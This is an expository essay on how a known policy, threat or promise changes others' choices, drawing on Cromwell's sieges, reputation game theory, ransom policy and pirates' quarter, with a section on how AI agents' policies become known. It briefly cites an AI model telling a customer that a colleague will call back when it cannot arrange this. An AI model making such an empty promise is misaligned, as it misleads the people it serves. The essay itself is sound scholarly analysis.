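# How the known policies of AI systems change what others do

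## What a known policy is, and how it can change another's choice

When people can predict how someone will behave, some of them act differently as a result. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied this effect in wars, in markets and, more recently, among AI systems that deal with one another. They call the rule an agent follows its policy, and they ask which policies an agent benefits from making known. An old-fashioned siege involves most of the same problem.

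On 11 September 1649, in the east of Ireland, Oliver Cromwell's army stormed the port of Drogheda and killed most of its defenders. The next day he wrote to the officer commanding the royalist garrison at Dundalk. In *For the Chief Officer Commanding in Dundalk*, Cromwell pointed out that Drogheda's governor had refused an offer of mercy. He then called on the officer to surrender Dundalk, and added that if he refused and came to harm, "you will know whom to blame". By the custom of the time, if a garrison refused a summons to surrender and the town was then taken by assault, its soldiers had no right to be spared, even if they gave themselves up.

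The officer had to judge whether he could hold the town and, if he gave it up, whether Cromwell would let his men live. He had little evidence on the second question. Archives Hub's *Viceroys and Chief Secretaries* reproduces Cromwell's earlier summons to Drogheda, in which he also warned of bloodshed without saying what would happen to men who yielded. About 200 of Drogheda's defenders had surrendered on a promise that they would live, but according to the colonel who made the promise, soldiers killed them about an hour later. Cromwell reported in *Letter 105* on 16 September that the enemy had "quitted" Dundalk and the nearby garrison of Trim, leaving Trim so fast that they abandoned their guns. Both garrisons fled instead of surrendering on terms. Cromwell doesn't give their reasons, but men who believed his threat and doubted that he would spare them would do the same.

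### Policies and acts

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it might face. The killing at Drogheda was a single act, and more than one policy could have produced it. Cromwell might have had a rule of killing those who refused a summons to surrender, or of killing everyone. He might also have had no settled rule, since he told Parliament that he forbade quarter "in the heat of the action". The officer at Dundalk needed to know how Cromwell treated men who surrendered when asked, and he could learn very little about that from a massacre of men who had refused.

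The distinction also matters because a good policy can require an act that the agent would rather avoid when the time comes. Once a garrison has laid down its arms, the attacker has what he wanted, and he must feed and guard any prisoners he takes. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes a "resolute" agent, which evaluates complete plans, adopts one, and carries it out even at points where breaking it would benefit the agent more. The argument for being resolute is that other agents will not make a contract with a known contract-breaker. This only works if they have some evidence of what the agent plans to do, for example from its past conduct or from simulating it.

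### Legible, credible, verifiable, benevolent

People often confuse four properties of a policy. A policy is legible when, before making their own choice, others can learn it well enough to predict what the agent will do. A threat or promise is credible when the counterpart (the adversary or partner whose choice is at stake) has good reason to think the agent will carry it out. A policy is verifiable when the counterpart can check it without taking the agent's word. It is benevolent when it serves the interests of the people it is applied to.

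A policy is often binding without being known, or known without being benevolent. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, recalls the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will contaminate the whole atmosphere if an atomic bomb explodes on Soviet soil. The machine binds the Soviets completely, but they have not told the Americans about it, so it deters nobody. If a commander kills every prisoner and all his enemies know it, his policy is perfectly clear to them but has no benevolence in it, and it gives them a reason to fight to the death.

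AI agents can be legible to one another without being verified. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, the economists Ao and Wu (2026) discuss the "Agent Card", a description that an AI agent makes available to other agents under one emerging standard. The card gives the agent's identity, provider, version and capabilities, but does not certify how the agent will behave. Ao and Wu also describe a population in which many people would gladly cooperate with anyone likely to do the same, but all of them defect because they cannot recognise one another.

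### Threats, assurances and signals

A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the other player to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Someone kicking the rock needs to know about its mass and the slope, while someone kicking the person also has to consider what that person expects and how they will respond. A known policy works by changing what the counterpart expects, which changes the counterpart's best response.

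Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who complies. A threat burdens its maker when it fails, and a promise does so when it succeeds. Coercion needs both. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a threat works only with a promise, sometimes unspoken, that whoever complies will escape the punishment. Threatening someone with certain death, he observed, "gives him no choice". In his example from Herodotus, the Persians hoped to detach some Ionian cities from their allies without a fight, so they told their ambassadors to begin by promising not to burn the cities' houses or temples. If the cities refused, the ambassadors were then to threaten them with slavery, castration for the boys, deportation for the girls and the loss of their land.

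The target has reason to doubt both the threat and the promise in such an offer. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes a one-time threat. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off and can no longer affect the target's choice. A target who foresees this refuses. The same reasoning weakens a promise of mercy, since the attacker has to keep it after taking the town.

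One remedy is commitment, a step that binds an agent to do something it might later prefer not to do. Cortés, landing in Mexico with a small force, destroyed his own ships in view of the Aztecs, so that both armies knew the Spaniards could not retreat. Slantchev uses a crisis game to model a similar move, burning the bridge behind one's own army. If both sides escalate, each loses 5. If only one escalates, it gains 1 and the side that backs down loses 1. When both are free to back down and each escalates one time in five, each loses 0.2 on average. A side that first makes its own retreat impossible can expect to gain 1, provided its rival sees this, because the rival would then rather back down and lose 1 than escalate and lose 5.

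Reputation is what others believe about an agent's policy based on its past conduct. It can have a similar effect when dealings repeat. Cromwell's conduct at Drogheda gave him a reputation at Dundalk within days, though it was much stronger evidence that he would carry out his threat than that he would show mercy.

A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer an agent's policy or type. A cheap signal takes almost no effort or sacrifice to send, whether it is true or false. *Empty Commitments* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that tells a customer a colleague will call back, when it has no way to get a colleague to do so. A costly signal is one that an agent with a different policy would have to give up a lot to copy. Slantchev argues, in separate work on coercion, that states' verbal threats in an international crisis generally have little influence until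 a show of force backs them up.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard setting for asking whether selfish players can cooperate is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Silence counts as cooperation with the other suspect, confession as defection. With one common choice of numbers, where higher is better, the first player receives:

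| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 (reward) | 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **First player defects** | 5 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

The second player's payoffs mirror these. In the one-shot version, they play once, each without knowing the other's move. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the best response whatever the other player does, and the two players finish with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

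Suppose the second player knows the first player's policy. If that policy is always to cooperate, a selfish second player still defects, getting 5 and leaving the first player with nothing. If the policy is to cooperate exactly when the second player does, the second player is choosing between 3 and 1, so it cooperates. Against a selfish player, making a cooperative policy known therefore helps the first player only if the policy responds to what the other player does. To follow such a policy, the first player must learn or predict the second player's move before choosing its own, which it cannot do in the plain one-shot game.

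Counterparts also differ in what they want. Ao and Wu give some players an extra benefit from mutual cooperation, large enough that they prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. If that benefit is worth 3 on the scale above, such a player cooperates once she thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If she can see that her opponent acts through an AI that cannot defect, her estimate rises to 100% and she cooperates. A selfish player facing the same AI can defect and be sure of getting 5.

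### The surrender choice in numbers

The garrison's problem needs only a little more arithmetic. Let victory be worth 1 to the defender, death 0, and captivity some value c in between. The defender wins with probability p, and believes with probability q that the attacker will honour a surrender. Suppose that the attacker kills any resisters he captures, and that a dishonoured surrender also means death. Fighting is then worth p and yielding is worth q times c, so the defender yields when

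q × c > p.

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.6, the defender does better by surrendering only if q exceeds one third. A defender who puts q at 0.9 values surrender at 0.54 and surrenders. One who puts q at 0.3 values surrender at 0.18, which is less than the 0.2 he expects from fighting, so he fights even though he expects to lose four times out of five. The attacker then has to storm a town that would have surrendered if the defender had believed the promise.

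The attacker can influence every term. Artillery lowers p. Treating prisoners decently raises c, and consistently keeping promises to them raises q, but each works only if the defender hears about it. Even a defender who trusts the enemy completely will sometimes fight, for example when c is 0.6 and he has a 70% chance of winning.

The inequality assumes that captured resisters die. If the attacker sometimes spares them too, resistance becomes less dangerous and early surrender less appealing, and much of the argument about mercy in war starts from this point. The inequality also leaves out flight, which the men at Dundalk and Trim chose, and it treats a garrison as one person. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End*, argue that surrender results from a collective-action problem, in which each soldier's decision to fight depends on whether he expects his comrades to fight too.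 A soldier who has never heard of the enemy's policy may still give up because he thinks the man beside him has heard of it.

### How an AI system's policy becomes known

Cromwell had letters and rumour. For an AI system there are four main channels, and they differ a good deal in reliability.

The developer can publish rules for its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The document includes hard rules that users and developers cannot override and defaults that they can. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. States have long done something comparable for their soldiers. *Order within Anarchy*, James Morrow's book on the laws of war, treats those laws as a source of expectations about how armies will act.

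A system can also build up a track record if somebody records what it does. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues that most AI agents treat every interaction as the first and keep no lasting memory of past behaviour, so reputations cannot develop.

Repeated testing can reveal a system's policy without the developer's cooperation. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models reconstruct hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour alone. In each of five rounds, a model observed the target playing 20 games and could also write up to five opponents to draw out revealing moves. The models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starter program's behaviour and the target's. The reconstructions also helped the models, especially the weaker ones, write programs that played better against the target, so a policy that can be inferred from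 behaviour can put its holder at a disadvantage. The targets were at most about 500 lines of code, and a large AI model is much harder to reconstruct.

Finally, a counterpart may be able to read an AI system's program itself, which is not possible with a human. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contrasts full transparency, where each program receives the other's exact code, with partial transparency, where it gets only limited information, such as a single score for how similar the two programs are.

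### Where the views part

There are six main views about which policies an agent should want others to know. The most familiar is that an agent benefits from keeping its word, because people remember. A harsher view, drawn from siege custom, is that an agent should spare only those who yield in time, so that mercy rewards early surrender. Others would honour every surrender, even a late one, so that no enemy ever has a reason to fight to the death. Advocates of proportionate retaliation want adversaries to know that punishment has a limit. A fifth view is that an agent should be unpredictable, because a predictable one is too easy to plan against. Finally, some computer scientists look to programs that read one another before they act and can make their cooperation depend on what they find.

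Much of the disagreement depends on two questions. The first is whether a counterpart can tell a real policy from one that is only displayed. In the surrender inequality, the answer determines whether an honest attacker can raise q further than a liar can. The second is whether adversaries exploit restraint once they know about it, since a garrison that is sure of mercy even after a failed defence has less to lose by resisting.

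## The case for being known to keep one's word

The most familiar of the six views is that an agent does better by following one fixed policy that everybody knows than by picking the best act each time. If the agent decides case by case, the other party knows it can act differently from the policy whenever that benefits it more, and plans for this. The agent can therefore end up worse off, even though it could always have done what the policy required.

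### Binding oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) uses a house sale to show how a buyer can gain by making one of his own options worse. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. If the buyer just announces that he won't go above $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the contract, the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

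The device can fail in several ways. The seller might find the third party and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. The seller might also bind himself first, to a price of $19,000, so that the buyer must accept it or walk away. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and the sale falls through although both wanted it. Clifton worries that AI systems could end up in "commitment races", each hurrying to bind itself to a threat before the others do. If the systems can watch one another closely, they may notice a commitment in time to avoid a clash. But being watched also makes committing more tempting, because a commitment can influence others only if they know about it.

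Few agents can arrange a convenient bet, so most rely on reputation. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than a private motorist, because the company will have other accidents to settle. If it gives in now, later claimants will expect it to give in again.

To measure how much an agent could gain by binding itself perfectly, economists use a model named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm can first commit itself to making 6 units, its rival's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. With the rival at 3, the leader would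 now prefer to cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. But a rival that expected this cut would make more than 3 units, so the leader benefits only if it can't change its mind. An agent's Stackelberg policy is the one it would most like to commit itself to, given that its counterparts will respond in their own interest. Its Stackelberg payoff is what it earns from that commitment.

### The chain store paradox

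In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Reinhard Selten showed that standard game theory sometimes leaves no room for reputation, which looks like a natural substitute for a binding contract. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells his story. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If he stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and he earns 1 by using his money elsewhere. If he enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

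Common sense suggests that the chain should fight early competitors to frighten off the rest. If it always shares, it earns 40 in total. Trockel points out that it earns 45 if fighting the first seven competitors keeps the next nine out, even if it makes nothing in the last four towns.

Selten's argument starts with the last town, where the chain has no later competitors to scare off. If the competitor there enters, the chain will share the market, because it earns 2 by sharing instead of 0 by fighting. The competitor knows this, so he enters. In the 19th town, the chain might want to fight to scare off the 20th competitor, but he will enter whatever happens. Fighting would therefore gain the chain nothing, so it shares, and the 19th competitor enters too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first. Even a competitor who has seen the chain fight in every earlier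 town should enter and expect it to share.

Selten didn't find this argument convincing as advice. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote him as saying that he would fight to deter if he were in the chain's position. He added that mathematically trained people saw the argument was valid but refused to act on it.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, attributed the argument's hard-to-believe conclusion to the assumption of common knowledge. Under this assumption, every competitor is certain that the chain prefers sharing to fighting, certain that all the others are certain of it, and so on. Competitors who are that certain can't learn anything from what the chain does, so it can't acquire a reputation.

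### What a small doubt changes

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assumed that competitors see a small chance that the chain is a tough type, which benefits from price wars and always fights. This gives an ordinary chain a reason to fight too. If it shares the market even once, it reveals that it is ordinary, and every later competitor enters. If it fights, competitors still can't rule out that it is tough.

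Selten's payoffs fit Kreps and Wilson's model, so it can be applied to his 20 towns. A competitor gets 2 if he enters and the chain shares the market, 0 if he enters and it fights, and 1 if he stays out, so he enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is less than 50%. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson found, when n towns remain, including his own, a competitor stays out if he thinks the chance that the chain is tough is greater than (1/2)ⁿ.

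Suppose everyone starts by putting this chance at one in ten. With 20 towns left, the threshold is about one in a million, so the first competitor stays out. That reveals nothing about the chain, so the estimate stays at one in ten and the next competitor stays out too. This continues until three towns are left, when the threshold is one in eight and the competitor enters. A tough chain is then sure to fight, while an ordinary one fights with probability one third, so if a fight follows, the remaining competitors raise their estimate from one in ten to one in four. The first 17 of the 20 competitors therefore stay away from a chain they think is 90% likely to be ordinary. If they start with an estimate of one in a thousand, the first 11 still stay away.

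Even less doubt can be enough. Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that fighting can benefit the chain even if every competitor knows it is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result in a model where competitors suspect that the chain may simply repeat its past behaviour. They also cite American and British government studies from the early twentieth century, which found many instances of shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. In another of their examples, Procter & Gamble met fierce price wars when it took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, which may have persuaded it not to enter New York City. The examples fit the theory, though Milgrom and Roberts admit it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines were trying to deter later rivals or just to beat the current one.

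A reputation for cooperation can work in the same way. By reasoning like Selten's, two selfish players who play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times should defect in every round. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that they instead cooperate until the last few rounds if each has a small chance of being committed to "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

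These results depend on which unusual type people have in mind. A small chance that the chain always shares would do nothing to keep competitors out. Wolitzky describes a 1986 result showing that a theorist who can invent any unusual type can turn a very wide range of outcomes into equilibria.

### How long a counterpart can hold out

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, removed most of this dependence. They considered one long-lived agent who meets a series of counterparts, each playing only once. If the counterparts give some chance, however small, to a type that always follows the Stackelberg policy, then a patient enough agent earns close to its Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the counterparts consider possible.

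An example from Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, shows why. A firm chooses between high and low effort while its customer chooses between a customised product and a standard one. Each cell gives the firm's payoff and then the customer's:

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single sale, the firm does better with low effort whichever product the customer buys. Customers who expect low effort buy the standard product, so the firm earns 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, customers would buy the customised product and the firm would earn 2. A customer who thinks the firm will choose high effort with probability x expects 3x from the customised product and 1 + x from the standard one, so she buys the customised product when x is above one half.

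Now suppose that customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is a committed type that always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm decides to imitate it. Some customers will still buy the standard product, but any customer who does so must have thought that high effort was at most 50% likely. Then she, and everyone watching, sees high effort. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the committed type is the old one divided by the probability that people had given to high effort:

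new belief = old belief ÷ probability of high effort.

Dividing by one half or less at least doubles the belief. It is at least 2% after the first holdout, and at least 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64% after the next five. Once the belief reaches 64%, customers must think high effort at least 64% likely, so they buy the customised product. At most six customers can therefore hold out, though they needn't be the first six.

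In general, if counterparts start with belief μ and adapt once they expect the policy with probability q, the number of holdouts can't exceed ln μ ÷ ln q. Here that is 6.6, so there can be at most six holdouts.

The cost to the firm depends on its patience, which economists describe with a discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, a payoff in the next period is worth 99% as much as the same payoff now. The worst case for the firm is that all six holdouts come at the start and it earns 0 from each. With k holdouts and a discount factor of δ, Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the guaranteed average payoff as

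δᵏ × committed payoff + (1 − δᵏ) × worst payoff.

Since 0.99⁶ is about 0.941, the firm can count on 0.941 × 2, or about 1.88 out of a possible 2. It doesn't have to make a high effort every time, but because it could, it gets at least this much in every equilibrium.

The starting belief matters little. If it is one in a million, at most 19 customers hold out and the guarantee is still 1.65. Patience matters much more. With a 1% belief and a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee falls to 1.06, barely more than the 1 that the firm earns when customers expect nothing of it. With a discount factor of 0.5, the guarantee is 0.03, too low to be useful.

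As Wolitzky points out, customers only have to expect high effort next time, without ever becoming convinced that the firm is the committed type. The ordinary firm in this example benefits purely by imitating a committed one, and the same calculation would apply to a firm that really was committed.

### Conduct that nobody sees

Levine and Fudenberg's argument relies on counterparts seeing what the agent does. They note that their result needs changing when the two sides don't move at the same time, because different policies can then look identical. For example, if customers first decide whether to buy and nobody does, nobody finds out how hard the firm would have worked, and it may never get the chance to prove itself.

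It is easier to build a reputation for carrying out threats than for keeping promises. If competitors doubt that a chain store will fight them, they enter the market and find out. A besieger can likewise show that he is willing to storm towns whenever a garrison resists, but he can't show that he spares men who surrender until some garrison takes the risk of surrendering. Cromwell was in this position after he stormed Drogheda.

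Even conduct that people see may be hard to interpret. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies the firm and its customers when customers see only a good or bad result, not the firm's effort. High effort makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In this setting, a reputation for high effort eventually disappears.

Suppose the firm has worked hard for years, and its customers now blame any bad result on bad luck. The firm can slack once, earn 3 instead of 2, lose almost no reputation, and do the same again later. No single lapse reveals what kind of firm it is, but over a long enough period its results are worse than a committed firm's would be, and customers work it out. If they could observe effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm, so it could have good reason never to slack.

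This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which concerns the firm's average payoff as seen from the start. At a discount factor of 0.99, payoffs after the first 500 periods make up less than 1% of that average, so a firm can earn a high average payoff from a reputation it later loses. Customers who arrive after the loss do worse, as would anyone relying on the firm's good conduct to continue.

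Still, some reputations seem to last for a very long time. One explanation Wolitzky discusses is that the agent's type occasionally changes, for example when a firm gets a new owner. Customers then never become completely sure what type of firm they are dealing with, so they keep paying attention and the firm has to keep behaving well. Something similar may happen when a developer replaces an AI model with a new version, since users can't be certain that the new version follows the old one's policy.

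The other explanation is that customers remember only the recent past. In one model of this kind, the firm behaves well until customers no longer remember its bad conduct, exploits the trust it has regained, and then starts again. Customers in that model are most at risk when they remember no bad conduct by the firm.

### Counterparts who also plan ahead

The customers in the example each buy once, so they only care what the firm will do today. A counterpart who will deal with the agent for years may also suspect that it will behave well only until he adapts to its policy, and then turn on him. No amount of good behavior beforehand can show him what it will do afterwards. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* shows that the payoff a committed-looking agent can be sure of is generally lower when its opponent is long-lived too.

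The guarantee can disappear even when both sides want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a game in which two players each earn 1 if both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise. There is a small chance that either player is committed to that action. If the players are equally patient, the game still has equilibria in which both earn almost nothing.

If both sides have reputations to protect, they may also fight for longer. Kreps and Wilson changed their chain store model so that the chain faces a single competitor repeatedly and is unsure whether this competitor is a tough type that enters whatever happens. An ordinary chain and an ordinary competitor may then both accept losses in a price war, each hoping the other will give in first.

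### Refusing to pay ransom

A government that refuses to pay ransoms follows a policy of this kind. Kidnappers who want money have no reason to seize its citizens if they know that it will never pay. The American and British governments have long said publicly that they do not make concessions to kidnappers. The policy is hardest to keep once someone has been taken, because paying may then be the surest way to get the hostage home.

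The calculation about holdouts suggests how many kidnappings it might take to establish such a policy. Suppose that a kidnapping costs the gang a tenth of the ransom it hopes for, counting both money and risk. Kidnapping then remains worthwhile until the gang thinks refusal is at least 90% likely. The threshold for the firm's customers was only 50%. Each refusal now multiplies the gang's belief that the government never pays by at least 1.11, compared with at least 2 in the firm's case. If kidnappers start with a 1% belief, as many as 43 kidnappings could take place before they stop, all of them ending in refusal. If they start at 50%, the limit is six. A government that can make its policy believable in advance, perhaps with a law that forbids payment, could therefore spare many people from being kidnapped. These numbers are invented, but the less a kidnapping costs relative to the ransom,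 the more refusals it takes to stop the kidnappers.

One way to test the policy is to compare how often kidnappers seize citizens of countries that pay ransoms and of countries that refuse. The comparison is hard to interpret because countries differ in how many of their citizens live and travel in dangerous places. Kidnappers may also take whoever is within reach and learn the hostage's nationality only afterwards, in which case no government's policy could have influenced the choice. Some kidnappers want publicity or a prisoner exchange more than money. And a family or an employer may pay the ransom when the government won't.

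Secret payments are a more serious problem. Schelling argued that an agent can stake its reputation on a position only if both the position and the final outcome become public. A government can publicly refuse to pay ransoms, but it can easily hide one paid through an intermediary. A government that never pays and one that pays secretly will both deny having paid, so a denial doesn't help kidnappers tell which kind they face. If they initially think there is a 1% chance that the government never pays, they should still think so after any number of denials.

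The gang that was paid may tell other gangs, so a government that pays in secret could keep its reputation for firmness among its voters but lose it among kidnappers.

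## The case for sparing only those who yield in time

An agent with a reputation for keeping its word must still decide what to promise and what to threaten. For centuries, European commanders who besieged a town promised to spare the garrison if it surrendered in time, and claimed the right to kill the soldiers if they had to Storm the walls. The laws of war now forbid this practice, but its supporters argued that it saved lives because garrisons that knew the rule would surrender sooner.

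### The custom of the siege

The historian Gavin Daly (2022), in *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century*, describes how a siege usually went. The attacking commander first summoned the town's governor to discuss surrender, and the governor nearly always refused. The attackers then dug trenches towards the walls, brought up heavy guns and opened fire. They repeated their offer as the siege went on, but the terms tended to get worse. A garrison that gave up in good time might march out with its weapons, free to fight again elsewhere. If it waited longer, its men might become prisoners of war.

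The deadline came when the guns had made a "practicable breach", a gap in the wall wide enough for assault troops to get through. The governor could still surrender at that point. If he refused and the attackers stormed the town, custom allowed them to kill the garrison and sack the town, which meant plunder and often the rape and murder of civilians. The jurist Alberico Gentili wrote, "Cities are sacked when taken; they are not sacked when surrendered."

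A breach made a good deadline because both sides could see it, although they didn't always agree on whether troops could get through it. At Bergen-op-Zoom in 1747, the Dutch thought the breach in their wall was impassable. The French attacked through it by surprise, and about 2,000 civilians died in the sack. A breach also gave a governor some protection from his own ruler, who might disgrace or even execute him for surrendering too early. Once the wall was open and no help was coming, most officers agreed that he had done enough.

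Daly gives three traditional justifications for the custom. Attackers regarded their losses after the breach as needless, blamed the defenders for them, and felt entitled to revenge. Plunder rewarded soldiers for the risks of the assault. The third justification, deterrence, is the only one that depends on anyone else knowing the policy. The punishment was meant to frighten other garrisons into surrendering earlier, which would save the besiegers men and time.

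The surrender inequality from earlier can show how deterrence should work. It assumed that defenders die if the town falls. Suppose instead that a defender has a chance m of ending up alive as a prisoner after a successful assault. Fighting is then worth

p + (1 − p) × m × c.

With p at 0.2 and c at 0.6, as before, surrendering to an attacker who is 90% likely to keep his word is worth 0.54, while fighting is worth only 0.2 if he kills every captive. But if 80% of the losers survive, fighting is worth about 0.58, so the garrison fights. Fighting becomes the better choice once m, the share of losers who survive, exceeds about 0.71. An attacker who is known to spare nearly everyone may therefore have to storm towns that would have surrendered to a harsher one.

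### The pirates' version

Pirates in the Atlantic and the Caribbean followed much the same rule in the early eighteenth century. The economist Peter Leeson's *Pirational choice* (2010) explains why. Pirates often had at least three times as many men and guns as the merchant ships they chased, so they could expect to win a fight. But even a fight they won could kill some of their own crew, damage their ship or sink the cargo they were after. They therefore promised to kill crews that resisted and to spare those that surrendered.

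In Leeson's model, the merchant crew first decides whether to resist, and the pirates then decide whether to kill the crew. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the crew's ranking first and the pirates' second:

| | Pirates spare the crew | Pirates kill the crew |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew surrenders** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Crew resists** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The outcome the crew would like most is to resist pirates who spare everyone, because it might get away and loses little if it doesn't. Its worst outcome is to surrender and die anyway. If the pirates kill everyone they capture, the crew would rather fight, since it then has a small chance of escaping.

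The pirates prefer to spare a crew that has surrendered (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to kill one that has resisted (2 rather than 1). The crew can foresee this, so it expects 3 from surrendering and 2 from resisting, and it surrenders. This is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each side's plan is its best choice at every point the game could reach, including those it never reaches.

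The result depends on the pirates' two rankings in the bottom row. Leeson ranks killing resisters above sparing them because mercy would damage the pirates' reputation for ruthlessness. Without that reputation to protect, he notes, killing them only leaves the pirates worse off. The pirates already have the ship, and sailors who expect to die may attack their captors. Swapping the two rankings would lead the pirates to spare everybody, so the crew would compare 4 with 3 and resist. The threat to kill resisters would then be empty, like the threat of Selten's chain store.

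The model therefore assumes that a reputation for killing was worth having, and doesn't show how pirates could get one. By Kreps and Wilson's reasoning, it would have been enough for merchants to suspect that some pirates would kill even when doing so left them worse off. Pirates encouraged that suspicion. Some told their captives that they would blow up their own ship before they let anyone hang them, and the captain Bartholomew Roberts took as his motto "a merry Life and a short one". Pirates also carried out their threat to kill those who resisted. According to a report from 1721, a Dutch ship held off Roberts's crew for four hours and killed many of them. When the pirates took the ship, they killed every man they found alive.

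The promise of mercy was easier to believe. Killing a crew that had surrendered gained the pirates nothing and might start a fight, so even pirates who didn't care about their reputation had reason to keep their word. Those who did care had another reason, because crews that expected to die either way would always resist. Pirates could also take the cargo and let the sailors go, while a besieger had to feed and guard his prisoners. After the Dutch city of Haarlem surrendered in 1573, the Duke of Alba had the garrison executed despite his earlier assurances.

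Pirates attached another condition to their mercy that was harder to enforce: they expected captives to hand over everything valuable. One merchant captain hung a bag of 11,000 gold coins out of his cabin window and cut the rope when the pirate Edward Low captured him. Low mutilated him and then killed all 32 people in the crew. Pirates could easily see when a ship was firing at them, but they couldn't easily tell whether a captive had hidden something, and they sometimes tortured people who had given up everything.

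### The black flag

The threat only helped pirates if merchants knew who was attacking them. Spanish coast guard ships also seized foreign merchant vessels, but they held government commissions and weren't supposed to slaughter crews that asked for mercy. Merchant sailors were therefore more willing to fight them. In 1718, Captain William Wyer asked his men whether they would defend their ship against an unknown vessel. They answered that if it was Spanish, they would stand by him as long as they lived, but that they wouldn't fight pirates. The vessel turned out to belong to the pirate Blackbeard, and the men abandoned their ship.

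Leeson argues that pirates flew the black flag, or Jolly Roger, to settle this doubt. The flag was a costly signal of the kind described earlier. Pirates already faced hanging, so flying it added nothing to their punishment, but a coast guard crew that flew it gave up its legal protection and could hang for piracy. If this risk had deterred every coast guard captain, merchants could have been certain that a ship flying it was a pirate ship. Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium.

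Some coast guard captains thought they were unlikely to be caught, and flew the flag anyway. One hoisted it whenever he met a ship he could overpower, and showed his commission from the governor of Puerto Rico whenever he met a warship. So the flag was good evidence that a ship was a pirate, but not proof. Leeson infers that there weren't many impostors, since merchants kept surrendering to the flag.

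Newspapers helped make both halves of the policy known. In 1718 the *Boston News-Letter* reported that pirates had butchered crews that resisted, and that this had frightened other sailors into refusing to fight. In 1723 the paper published the written rules of Low's company, which promised "Good Quarters to be given when Craved". Britain passed a statute in 1721 to force armed merchant ships to resist, but it did not succeed.

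Most merchant ships gave up without a fight, but that alone doesn't show that the threat worked, because a crew outnumbered three to one might surrender even to pirates who never killed anyone. The statute is better evidence, because it suggests that the government thought many crews were giving up ships they could have defended. Wyer's men are better evidence still, though they were only one crew. They were ready to fight the approaching ship if it was Spanish, and changed their minds because of who was on board.

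### Why sacks became rare

On land, meanwhile, western European armies were storming and sacking fewer towns. The Duke of Marlborough conducted 26 sieges in the Low Countries during the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), and every one ended in a negotiated surrender. A defender of the old custom could argue that it was working, since commanders had no need to sack towns that surrendered under the threat.

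Daly gives several other reasons for the change. Artillery had become more powerful, so a garrison had less chance of holding a breach. Officers increasingly accepted that a governor could surrender with honour once the wall was open, or even before. Louis XIV is said to have told one overzealous officer that playing the hero at the wrong time would make him a laughing stock. States also paid and disciplined their soldiers better, wars had less to do with religion, and military writers began to teach that humanity was part of a soldier's profession. In 1769 a British officer wrote that armies no longer let their soldiers plunder captured towns. Yet garrisons had kept surrendering once their walls were breached, so fear of a sack was probably not their main reason.

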